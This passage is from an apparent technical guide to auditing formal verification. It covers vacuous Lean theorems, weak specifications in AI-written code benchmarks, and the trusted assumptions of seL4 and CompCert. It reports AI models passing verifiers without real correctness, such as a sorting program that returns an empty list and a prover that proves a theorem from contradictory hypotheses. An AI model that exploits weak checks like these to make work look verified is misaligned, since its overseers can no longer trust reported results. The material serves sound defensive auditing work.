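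Their method changes part of the property and runs the model checker again. Replacing "granted" with "false" gives the property that every request is followed by something impossible, which can hold only if there are no requests. If the changed property passes, the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which a request occurs. The original property also holds in that run, so the engineer can see a request being granted. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness.

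Beer and colleagues handled only a limited class of properties and did not test every part of a property. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* extended the idea to a much larger class and to every part. In the general definition, a property passes vacuously if it would still pass with some part of it replaced by anything at all. If that part occurs only once, it is enough to try the replacement that makes the property hardest to satisfy, instead of infinitely many. That replacement is "false" for "granted" and "true" for "request".

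The wider definition also catches harmless cases. If "request" makes no difference, the chip keeps issuing grants whether or not anyone asks, which is correct behavior for a chip that serves its devices in rotation. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman noted that users find some vacuity reports meaningless and proposed ranking reports by how likely the changed property is to hold in a random run. "No request ever occurs" has probability 0 and "grants keep coming" has probability 1, so a chip that satisfies the first is much more alarming than one that satisfies the second.

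### Looking for a contradiction

The most direct way to test whether a Lean theorem is empty is to keep its hypotheses and try to prove False from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated this with two standard tactics, one for simplification and one for linear arithmetic. Their full set of checks also searched for counterexamples and for added axioms. They ran it on about 10,000 problem statements, counting repeats, and found 398 faults that a machine could certify. Half of these were axioms in a single collection, so contradictory hypotheses account for only part of the total.

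One example in their report shows how harmless a contradictory hypothesis can look. The problem, from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an endless repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. Whoever formalized it wrote that no natural number smaller than N is a period. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and moving a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every sequence. An AI prover derived False from this contradiction and so proved the theorem without doing any of the problem's mathematics. The correct hypothesis covers only numbers strictly between 0 and N.

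The same test applies to axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* declares as an axiom that a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a nonempty set of comparisons that never ranks two options both ways. But in the printed code, a user can give a reward model any preference relation. A relation that ranks A above B and compares nothing else fits a dataset with that single comparison but isn't complete, so the axiom implies False.

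Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that none exists. No algorithm can detect every contradiction, and the tactics in these tools detect only fairly simple ones.

### Replacing the conclusion

Contradictory hypotheses imply every proposition, so an auditor can test for them by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition, about which nothing is assumed, and checking whether the existing proof still compiles. `within_budget` fails this test because its proof works for any conclusion. The test resembles Beer and colleagues' replacement of "granted" with "false", and it needs no new proof search.

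Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, automated the test. They were using AI agents to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, into Lean. Their checker swaps the goal for a meaningless proposition called `VacQ` and runs the old proof again. The case that led them to build it concerned the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of a complex number z = x + iy. The reference work describes the zeros of C, the points where it equals 0, for positive x and y. It lists them in order of absolute value, their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed three things:

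- every entry in the list is a zero with positive x and y
- the list contains every such zero
- x increases from each entry to the next

The last assumption orders the zeros of C by their real part x instead of by absolute value, which makes the set of assumptions contradictory. If x + iy is a zero of C, so is its mirror image y + ix. Far out in the list, y shrinks toward 0, so the mirror images of those zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. Some zero therefore has a smaller real part than the first entry. The list must contain that zero, but the assumption requires the real parts to increase from the first entry onward.

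The theorem had a complete proof. An AI model had translated the Lean statement back into English, and another had judged the translation faithful to the source. When Mei and Douglas later compared methods, the vacuity check flagged the statement, but every other method they tried accepted it, including direct review by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This isn't surprising, because "in increasing order" looks right to anyone comparing two sentences, and seeing the problem takes some knowledge of where the zeros are.

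The check also raises many false alarms. It flagged 39 statements across three existing datasets. The datasets already labeled 13 of these as incorrect, expert review found new defects in 5, and the other 21 were fine. Two of the datasets had no finished proofs, so the check could only look for statements with trivial proofs in those. Impossibility results can also cause false alarms. "No agent can obey every order and never leak the keys" is a true and useful theorem, and proving it means deriving a contradiction from those two hypotheses.

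The test can also miss a contradiction that the proof does not use. If the conclusion of `within_budget` were that the agent never leaks the keys, its author could prove it from `harmless` alone. That proof would not compile with an arbitrary conclusion, so the theorem would pass the test even though no agent meets its hypotheses.

### Finding examples and counterexamples

An auditor can show that the hypotheses don't contradict each other by constructing a concrete system and proving in Lean that it meets all of them. For the repaired version of `within_budget`, the policy that waits when told to leak the keys is a sufficient example. Trying to find an example for the original version would have exposed the problem in about a minute. The best example is the formal model of the deployed system, because a toy example, such as an agent that can only wait, may satisfy many safety hypotheses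 just because it is so simple.

An auditor can also drop a hypothesis and look for a system that violates the conclusion. `never_over` has no hypotheses, but its formal model includes the guard's test, which the auditor can remove instead. A single request for 150 then brings `paid` to 150, which violates the conclusion, so the theorem depends on the guard's test. No such counterexample exists for `0 ≤ 100 - s.paid`, so that inequality is trivial. If only one hypothesis turns out to be unnecessary, the theorem is stronger than its author realized, though it is worth asking why the author thought the hypothesis mattered.

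Software can do part of this search by checking whether the statement is too easy to prove. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) runs six of Lean's automatic tactics on a statement, with 10 seconds each for five of them and 30 for the last, and calls the theorem trivial if any succeeds. The result depends on how the theorem is stated. The tactics may prove one version in seconds but need ten times the time allowed for another that uses different definitions. A substantial theorem may also have a short proof, so if a tactic succeeds, that is a reason to read the statement rather than reject it.

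*Sage* (2026) describes two empty forms that a safety claim could easily take. One is "P or not P", which is true of every proposition. For example, a theorem might state that an agent either stays within its permissions or does not. The other form asserts that some set contains exactly the things with a given property, such as "There is a set of actions that contains exactly the harmless ones." One can prove this by naming "the set of harmless actions", without identifying a single harmless action. The theorem therefore doesn't give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, though it may sound as if it does.

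### Definitions that someone has to read

`aligned_never_harms` passes all four tests even though it is circular. Its hypothesis contains no contradiction, and `h` cannot be used to prove an arbitrary conclusion. A policy that always waits is aligned if waiting does no harm, and without the hypothesis the conclusion is false for a policy that leaks the keys. To find the circularity, the auditor has to expand the definitions until only basic terms remain and then compare the hypotheses with the conclusion.

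A theorem can look normal but be empty because of a definition outside its statement. Some of the empty statements that AI models produced for *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems in Lean, relied on a central concept defined as `True`. A safety theorem could have the same fault if someone wrote `def Authorized (a : Action) : Prop := True` as a placeholder and forgot to replace it.

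An AI-written formalization can pass the checker, perhaps with a complete proof, without meaning what the original statement meant. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) calls this general problem semantic hallucination. In the paper's simplest example, a model formalizing "3/2 = 1.5" leaves out the type of the numbers. Lean then assumes whole numbers and rounds the division down, so the provable statement is 3/2 = 1.

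The Lean Compass tool lists the definitions a person needs to read. It starts from the theorem statement, collects every definition used there, then every definition those use, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only inside a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked that part and it cannot change what the statement means. It also assumes that Lean's standard library and Mathlib are correct. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, this cut the list from 227 items to 14.

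Lean Compass reduces reading less when a project consists mostly of definitions. For five theorems about a cryptographic signature scheme, Yanahama and Sannai report an average reduction of only 27%. Safety proofs about real systems will probably be closer to that figure, because the formal model of a system is a large set of definitions. Lean Compass only selects what to read, so a reader can still miss a circular definition spread over several files.

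Even careful reading and a good example leave some failures undetected. The example shows that some system meets the hypotheses, but the deployed one may not. A substantial theorem about agents that obey every harmless order, for instance, would not apply to an agent that sometimes ignores such orders. A theorem can also have real content and still guarantee too little, such as one that rules out an agent leaking the keys but not selling them.

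## Testing whether the specification is too weak

A specification is too weak if it allows behavior its author would reject. The kernel can't detect this, so an auditor has to look for such behavior.

In the notation {P} C {Q}, either condition can make the specification too weak. The postcondition Q may allow too many outputs, or the precondition P may leave out inputs that occur in use. For example, a proof that a guard is safe for requests below 10 doesn't cover a request for 50.

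Whether a specification is too weak depends on its purpose. A guard that refuses every payment satisfies `never_over`. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to limit losses, but a proof of `never_over` does not show that the guard handles payments correctly.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications to test whether AI models could write programs together with proofs that the programs meet them. One task is to sort a list of whole numbers and remove duplicates, so that [5, 3, 5] becomes [3, 5]. With the names changed and the notation slightly simplified, its specification is:

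```lean
def SortDedup (input output : List Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, x ∈ output ↔ x ∈ input ∧ output.count x = 1) ∧
  output.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

An AI model submitted a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. In the first condition, `↔` means "exactly when", and Lean groups the two parts joined by `∧` ("and") before it applies `↔`. A number x must therefore be in the output exactly when it is in the input and also occurs once in the output. For an empty output, the logic goes as follows:

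1. `x ∈ output` is false for every x, because the list has no elements.
2. `output.count x` is 0 for every x, so `output.count x = 1` is false.
3. An "and" with a false part is false, so everything to the right of `↔` is false, even when x is in the input.
4. Both sides of `↔` are false, so they agree and the first condition holds.
5. The last line requires every element to be at most as large as each later one. An empty list has no two elements that could break this rule.

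Many other wrong outputs also meet the specification. If a number is missing from the output, its count is 0 and both sides of `↔` are false, whether or not the input contains the number. The condition does exclude duplicates and numbers that were never in the input, but the specification still allows any selection of the input's distinct numbers, as long as they are in order. The benchmark file's sample input, [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], has six distinct numbers, so the specification allows 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of which is right.

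One tempting repair is to move the brackets so that `output.count x = 1` stands on its own, outside the `↔`. But then every whole number would have to occur exactly once in the output, which no finite list can achieve, so no program could meet the specification. A version that works is:

```lean
def SortDedupFixed (input output : List Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, x ∈ output ↔ x ∈ input) ∧
  output.Pairwise (· < ·)
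```

The first condition now requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The second requires each element to be smaller than every later one, which puts the list in order and excludes duplicates, since no number is smaller than itself. Each input has exactly one output that meets both conditions, and that output is empty only if the input is.

The benchmark's software prevented models from editing specifications, so the model had not tampered with the task. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from another language. One weak specification was for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers in signal processing. Its theorem requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length satisfies it.

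### Three questions behind one acceptance rate

Developers of AI coding systems often report a single figure, the share of programs that a verifier accepted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) splits this figure into three questions: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

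They illustrate the difference with a program that should return the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where programmers state postconditions in `ensures` clauses. In one version, the specification file defines the maximum correctly, but the program has no `ensures` clause. The verifier still checks, for instance, that the program finishes, but proves nothing about the result. In the other version, the `ensures` clause uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which allows any non-negative output, so the verifier accepts a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

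A correct `MaxCorrect` must require both that the output is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger than the output. For [5, 3, 7], the first condition alone would allow 3, and the second alone would allow 1,000.

To measure how often the answers differ, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another group's system, in which an AI model writes Dafny programs that a compiler then translates into Python. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function defined in the specification. The share with such a reference was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other benchmarks.

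The likely cause is the sample program in the prompt, which has no postcondition. It lists its expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the system, which did what its designers intended. But anyone who took "99.1% verified" to mean the programs were proved correct would have been badly misled.

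Software can check in under 10 milliseconds whether a theorem refers to the specification, but Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not prove the theorem is empty. For example, a program that doubles a number might have the postcondition `result == 2 * x` written directly in its code. This fails the check even though it describes the result completely. The check also accepts a reference to a predicate defined as `true`, which any result satisfies.

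They also tested their own system, which rejects any program without such a reference. It wrote Rust programs for two sets of tasks, and they ran the fully verified ones on tests hidden from the system. On one set, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 did (14.82%). These rates are only a rough indicator of weak specifications, because some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, and the study did not separate the causes. The hidden tests also miss a weak specification when the program happens to be correct. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a stricter series of checks, which included running their postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs.

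### How good AI-written specifications are

Four other studies from 2026 examined AI-written specifications more directly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, had five AI models write specifications and proofs for 762 small Rust programs. Verus, a verifier for Rust, accepted about half of the results. The study put 7,081 of these through three checks:

- whether the precondition is impossible or the postcondition always true
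- whether the specification gives the right answer on a set of test cases
- whether Verus can prove it equivalent to a reference specification

Only 42.3% passed all three. One specification that failed, for a program that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the output to have the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification would allow the answer [9].

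The 42.3% figure probably understates the quality of the specifications, because Verus sometimes fails to prove an equivalence that holds. Of the specifications that failed a check, 55% failed only because a proof attempt was unsuccessful. That leaves roughly a quarter of all accepted specifications with a demonstrated problem, such as a test case on which they differ from the reference.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked AI agents to write only the specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while those of two other leading models did so for 57.8% and 51.1%. In one problem, the program must divide a range of whole numbers into pairs whose members have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification instead required that the two numbers not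 both be even, which allows the pair (3, 6).

A model that can solve a problem may still specify it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and asked it to solve each one with an ordinary program instead. It solved 153.

It also matters whether the original requirement was in English or already formal. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three models annotate 303 C functions for the verifier VeriFast, producing 2,727 outputs. Of the resulting preconditions and postconditions, 87% were equivalent to the requirements the models had received, 5% were stronger, 4% were weaker and 3% differed in some other way. The models weakened the requirements in 114 of the 909 outputs based on English requirements, but in only 2 of the 1,818 based on formal ones. These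 figures include outputs that VeriFast rejected, and it accepted only 31.4% of the total. An auditor should still ask whether a person wrote the formal specification before the AI system started work, or whether the AI system wrote it from a description.

Models can write much better specifications when tests guide them. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) let models revise their work on 110 Dafny programs until the verifier accepted both the program and a set of tests. By manual comparison, 96.4% of the specifications were equivalent to an expert's.

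The rates from these studies aren't comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and standards of correctness. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and probably make fewer of these mistakes. All four studies used short programs, mostly textbook and competition exercises for which someone already knew what a right answer looked like. Specifying what an AI agent must never do is harder, so even the best of these rates doesn't justify skipping the checks below.

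### Four ways to find a weak specification

**Try the laziest program.** The auditor starts with the least a program could do, such as returning an empty list or zero, returning its input unchanged or refusing every request, and checks whether it would meet the specification. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed both `SortDedup` and the faulty `MaxCorrect`. For the spending guard, the laziest program refuses every payment. If the company also wants payments to go through, it needs a second theorem:

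```lean
theorem pays_if_room (requests : List Nat) (a : Nat)
    (room : (run requests).paid + a ≤ 100) :
    (run (requests ++ [a])).paid = (run requests).paid + a
```

The guard must pay a new request `a` in full if the amount already paid leaves room for it. The hypothesis has to be about `paid`, because if it were about `counter`, a guard whose counter starts at 100 would meet the specification without ever paying anything.

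**Run the postcondition on outputs known to be wrong.** The program isn't needed for this. The auditor takes an input, writes down one right output and several wrong ones, and evaluates the postcondition on each. For the input [5, 3, 5], the two sorting specifications give these results:

| Output | Fault | `SortDedup` | `SortDedupFixed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| [] | Everything missing | Allowed | Excluded |
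| [5] | 3 missing | Allowed | Excluded |
| [5, 3] | Wrong order | Excluded | Excluded |
| [3, 5, 5] | Duplicate | Excluded | Excluded |
| [3, 4, 5] | 4 not in the input | Excluded | Excluded |

Each wrong output should break a different requirement. If the only wrong output were [5, 3], `SortDedup` would look fine.

Many postconditions cannot be run directly because they are logical formulas about infinitely many values. For example, `SortDedup` covers every whole number x, although checking the numbers in the two lists is enough. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns such formulas into ordinary Rust code. They took many of their wrong outputs from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devise to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 76.6% of the problems when judged only on valid inputs and right outputs, but adding invalid inputs and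 wrong outputs reduced this to 57.8%.

In Dafny, the verifier can check whether a specification is too weak without running the program. An auditor writes a test that calls the program and asserts the expected result, and the verifier has to prove the assertion from the program's specification, without using its code. Faria and colleagues describe a search that returns a position where a value occurs, or −1 if it is absent. One AI-written postcondition set conditions for a result of −1 and for results of 0 or more, but none for results below −1. The code was correct and the verifier accepted it, but every test failed because the postcondition also allowed answers such as −7.

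**One way to test a specification is to change the program and see whether a proof still exists.** Programmers have long judged test suites in a similar way, by inserting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. If the guard's limit changes from 100 to 101, `never_over` becomes false, so the specification protects the limit. `never_over` stays true if the limit changes to 10 or if the guard records payments without making them, but either change makes `pays_if_room` false.

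If the proof still compiles after a change, the auditor should ask whether the change matters, since some changes are harmless. If the proof no longer compiles, the theorem may still be true and need only a new proof. The auditor should look for an input that violates the specification, such as a single request for 101 when the limit is 101.

**Someone who didn't write the specification can restate it in words.** This person should not have read the description it came from, and should see the specification with neutral names, because a name like `SortDedup` reveals the intended meaning. A careful restatement of the `SortDedup` specification would be "Every number in the output comes from the input and appears once, and the output is in order." The author can then notice that the specification doesn't require the output to include every number in the input.

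Writing a restatement of a specification is safer than asking whether it matches its description, because a reader who knows the intended meaning tends to see it in the formula. AI models are unreliable at judging the match. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test. People find it hard too. In the VeriFast study, at least two researchers independently compared each specification with the original requirements. They disagreed more than 275 times on specifications that started from English descriptions, mostly because the English was ambiguous.

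### How far tests can settle what a specification should require

Testing can show that a specification is wrong but can't prove that it is right. In *VerusEval*, the test cases rejected 23.6% of the accepted specifications. Of those that passed every available case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, but the tests can't show which.

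To find out what their tests miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications known to be equivalent to the reference. Each change made one condition stronger or weaker. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes, including 391 of 394 strengthened preconditions and 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. Many changes went undetected because another condition still ruled out the same test cases. For example, after the researchers deleted a requirement that a number N be positive, every invalid test input still broke a different requirement, so the specification rejected them all.

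Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a few dozen tests of each kind would expose most of the faults that their full collection found. Further tests mostly repeated the same types of mistake, so an auditor gains more from adding a new kind of wrong output than from adding another hundred of a familiar kind.

Tests also depend on someone's judgment of what is right, which can be mistaken. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of their reference specifications that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. One of the 36 was for a program that returns the smallest number in an array. It did not require the result to be in the array, and according to a comment in the file, this requirement had been lost in translation from Dafny. Eleven AI-written specifications included the requirement, so the comparison had marked them as different from the reference. After the researchers repaired the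 reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it.

Sometimes a specification is hard to test because nobody has decided what the right answer is. In Faria and colleagues' search example, the description asked for any position where the value occurs, but one AI-written specification required the first. The verifier accepted this stricter specification because the code always returned the first position. The researchers caught the difference with a test that was supposed to fail. It asserted that a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns position 0, which the specification should not guarantee. They could write this test only because they had already decided that any position would do.

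The spending guard raises a similar question. Suppose the agent has spent 80 and requests another 50. `never_over` and `pays_if_room` both allow the guard to pay 20 of it. A supplier might accept a partial payment or treat it as a breach of contract, and a proof can't determine whether the company wants the guard to make one. But a manager who can't read Lean can answer that question when shown this example.

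Codeforces has official programs that judge whether outputs are correct, but nobody has an equivalent for the safety of an AI agent. An auditor can collect known bad behavior from past incidents and from people hired to attack the system, then check whether the specification excludes each case. Some cases may be impossible to express. For example, `State` records how much money has left the account but not who received it, so no specification written in terms of `State` can exclude paying a thief without also excluding legitimate payments of the same amount.

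## Listing what the proof assumes, with seL4 and CompCert as models

Even with a strong specification, a theorem doesn't apply to a deployed system that breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. This happened with the spending guard when its unwritten assumption `paid = counter` failed. An auditor therefore needs a list of everything the proof assumes. seL4 and CompCert have such lists, along with long records of the bugs that people later found in the listed items.

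### What the seL4 proofs link

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A bug in it can expose every program that runs on top. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used Isabelle to prove that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows.

The seL4 proof uses a third description, the executable specification, between the abstract specification and the C code. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the three differ. In the abstract specification, it may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

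To link two descriptions, Klein and colleagues defined a relation R that pairs each state s of the detailed one with matching states σ of the abstract one. They then proved the following for every possible step:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

This means that whenever the detailed system takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that ends in a matching state. If the two start in matching states, by induction every run of the C code corresponds to a run the specification allows.

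The same method would catch a bug in a C version of the spending guard. Suppose the company stores `counter` as a 32-bit number, which wraps around to 0 after 4,294,967,295. With `counter` at 80, a request for 4,294,967,295 brings the total to 79, so the guard approves it. The Lean model refuses this request because its numbers have no upper limit. No step of the model matches the C code's behavior, so the refinement proof fails. Klein and colleagues used machine-sized numbers even in most of the abstract specification, so limits like this are visible there.

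The formal model of seL4 also lets ordinary programs change anything they have access to, in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The seL4 paper concedes that a cynic could call the result a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. It answers that the specification is easier to analyze because it uses simpler concepts and, in the same notation, is a third the size of the C code.

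Later proofs extended the chain in both directions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, an overview from the organization behind the project, describes these links:

| Link | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Security properties to abstract specification | Without authorization, a program cannot change data, interfere with other programs' resources or learn information |
| Abstract specification to C code | The C code does only what the specification allows |
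| C code to binary | The machine code does what the C code does |
| Access plan to running system | A startup program sets up access rights as the plan describes |

The security theorems also have conditions that depend on how the customer configures the system. Integrity, for example, requires that nobody has given isolated programs write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns in fixed time slots, so it doesn't cover programs in the same domain.

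### The published assumptions, one by one

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted base. On Arm, this includes about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the microkernel and controlling hardware directly. This code saves and restores the registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. If it restored the wrong value, a program could resume with another program's data, even though the proof about the C code is correct.

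The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code. They assume that seL4 is already in memory and in a consistent state. The developers therefore proved that every step preserves seL4's invariants, but not that the invariants hold at the start. Klein and colleagues established over 150 invariants, including one that the microkernel's objects never overlap in memory. If the boot code created two overlapping objects, that invariant would be false at the start, and the proof that each step preserves it would not show that it holds later.

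The proofs also assume that seL4 correctly manages the caches, which hold quick-access copies of memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent translations of programs' addresses into physical ones. They further assume that managing these has no other effect on seL4's behavior. If an outdated translation stayed in the TLB, a program could keep using memory that seL4 had already taken away.

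seL4 has had bugs in its cache management. On some Arm platforms, it cleared memory in the cache without writing the change to main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed this bug, which affected every version since 4.0.0. The Foundation considered it hard to exploit because real systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash on Armv7 processors when a program requested a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped.

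Virtual memory is a subtler case. The developers fully verified how seL4 uses it to separate programs, but seL4's own reads and writes also pass through address translation, while the proofs treat the microkernel's memory as a simple, fixed range of addresses. To justify this, the developers identified the conditions seL4 must meet and proved that it meets them. Isabelle can't check that the list of conditions is complete, so the Foundation asks readers to trust the developers on this. If they missed one, seL4 could write to a different place from the one in the formal model.

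The hardware assumption is that the processor behaves as its formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating limits. A cosmic ray could flip the bit that records whether a program may write to a page, and seL4 would then allow the write. An attacker can break this assumption deliberately with the row-hammer attacks described earlier.

The assumption most likely to fail in an ordinary product concerns direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. A driver that gives a network card the wrong address could make it overwrite seL4. Some systems have hardware that restricts which addresses a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes this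 hardware into account. The drivers of DMA devices therefore need their own proofs.

The seL4 Foundation also assumes that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked these proofs correctly. It considers both assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than those about code and hardware, and the bugs found so far support this.

### How the compiler left the trusted base

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated seL4 correctly. Heiser (2026), the lead designer of seL4, explains that GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. He adds that C is ambiguous in places, so even a bug-free compiler could give the code a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

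Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, solved this by checking GCC's output instead of verifying GCC:

1. They started with the exact formal model of the C code that the earlier proof had used.
2. A tool in another proof assistant, HOL4, turned the machine code into mathematical functions. It proved that each function matches the effect of the code in a detailed formal model of Arm processors.
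3. They converted both versions into a simple common language of assignments, tests and function calls.
4. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, searched for an input on which the two versions differ. If a solver proves that there is none, the machine code is correct for that function. Loops also needed an induction that matches points in the C loop with points in the compiled one.

The results depended on how aggressively GCC optimized the code:

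| | Optimization level 1 | Optimization level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |

At compiler optimization level 1, the proofs covered every function that the earlier verification had covered. Of the 26 aborted cases, 21 were hardware operations that the C proof had also assumed to be correct. But seL4 normally used level 2, and switching to level 1 made it 15–20% slower. A vendor who chose the faster setting would have lost part of the guarantee without changing the C code. The compiler settings therefore belong on an auditor's list of assumptions. The seL4 Foundation still requires particular settings for the binary proof.

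Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, but they found an assumption that the earlier proof had not addressed. C lets compilers assume that pointers to different types never refer to the same memory. seL4 violates this assumption when it clears memory for reuse, so GCC could have reordered the code in a harmful way. The new proof is good evidence that GCC did not do this.

Validation removed GCC from the trusted base but added the translation tools, the solvers and the program that loads the binary into memory. The Foundation acknowledges that the solvers provide less assurance than Isabelle. The trade was still a good one, because a bug in the checking tools matters only if it hides a mistake that GCC made.

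### Which processors and settings the proofs cover

Each seL4 proof applies to particular processors and build settings. Combining the Foundation's list with its 2026 announcements gives this picture:

| Version | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX8MM board | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
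| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The seL4 Foundation announced the 64-bit Arm confidentiality proof, which the company Proofcraft carried out. For RISC-V, Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that the verification had reached the machine code, but the Foundation's list gives binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite board. The list may be incomplete, but an auditor should ask for the proof itself because of such discrepancies. A customer with a RISC-V product should find out whether anyone has run the binary correctness check on that product's build.

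The C proofs rule out crashes from null pointers, which happen when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. The 2024 release fixed such a crash in a version that combined several processor cores with support for virtual machines. Nobody had verified that combination, though users generally assumed it worked. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a critical bug in unverified x86 versions with virtualization. The bug crashed the system and broke the isolation between programs.

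Andronick warned users in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel. The project provides a settings file for each verified version, such as `ARM_verified.cmake`, which an auditor can compare with the product's build settings. Most modern products have several cores, which the proofs do not yet cover. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists the third quarter of 2028 as the completion date for the proofs of one multicore design, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

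### Timing channels

seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the formal model includes every channel through which information can leak. The seL4 Foundation lists this assumption, which it knows to be false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only leaks through channels in the model, such as the microkernel's memory.

The seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, which reveal a secret through how long something takes. Suppose two programs share a cache. One fills the cache with its own data, waits for the other to run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used, and this may depend on a secret key. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the proofs have no concept of time, so they can't rule out such an attack.

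Researchers have since added defenses against timing leaks to an experimental version of seL4, which takes extra precautions when it switches between groups of programs, called domains. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) aims to extend the existing confidentiality proofs to cover these defenses. Sison (2026) says this work is still under way and that the result will depend on suitable hardware features. Sison's September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, still listed verifying the newest mechanisms for communication between domains as a next step. For now, an auditor should treat the absence of timing leaks in seL4 products as unproved and ask for measurements.

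### CompCert's theorem

Sewell and colleagues had also tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. They weren't satisfied, because CompCert's formal model of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proofs. For other C programs, CompCert's advantage is that its proof covers every program it compiles, so nobody has to check each output separately.

In simplified form, the theorem in the CompCert manual is:

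For every source program S and compiled program C, if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, then C behaves in a way that S allows.

As a result, if someone proves that S never takes some observable harmful action, C never takes it either. "Behaves" covers a program's inputs and outputs, certain memory accesses that the C language standard treats as externally visible, and whether and how the program ends. It doesn't cover running time or memory use, so a compiled guard that takes an hour to approve each payment would still satisfy the theorem.

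The theorem also doesn't cover programs that do something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. It applies only when the compiler produces code, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

CompCert's proof covers most of the parser and 15 compilation passes, including every optimization. According to the manual, this is about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. Other programs read the source text before these passes and turn the result into an executable file afterward.

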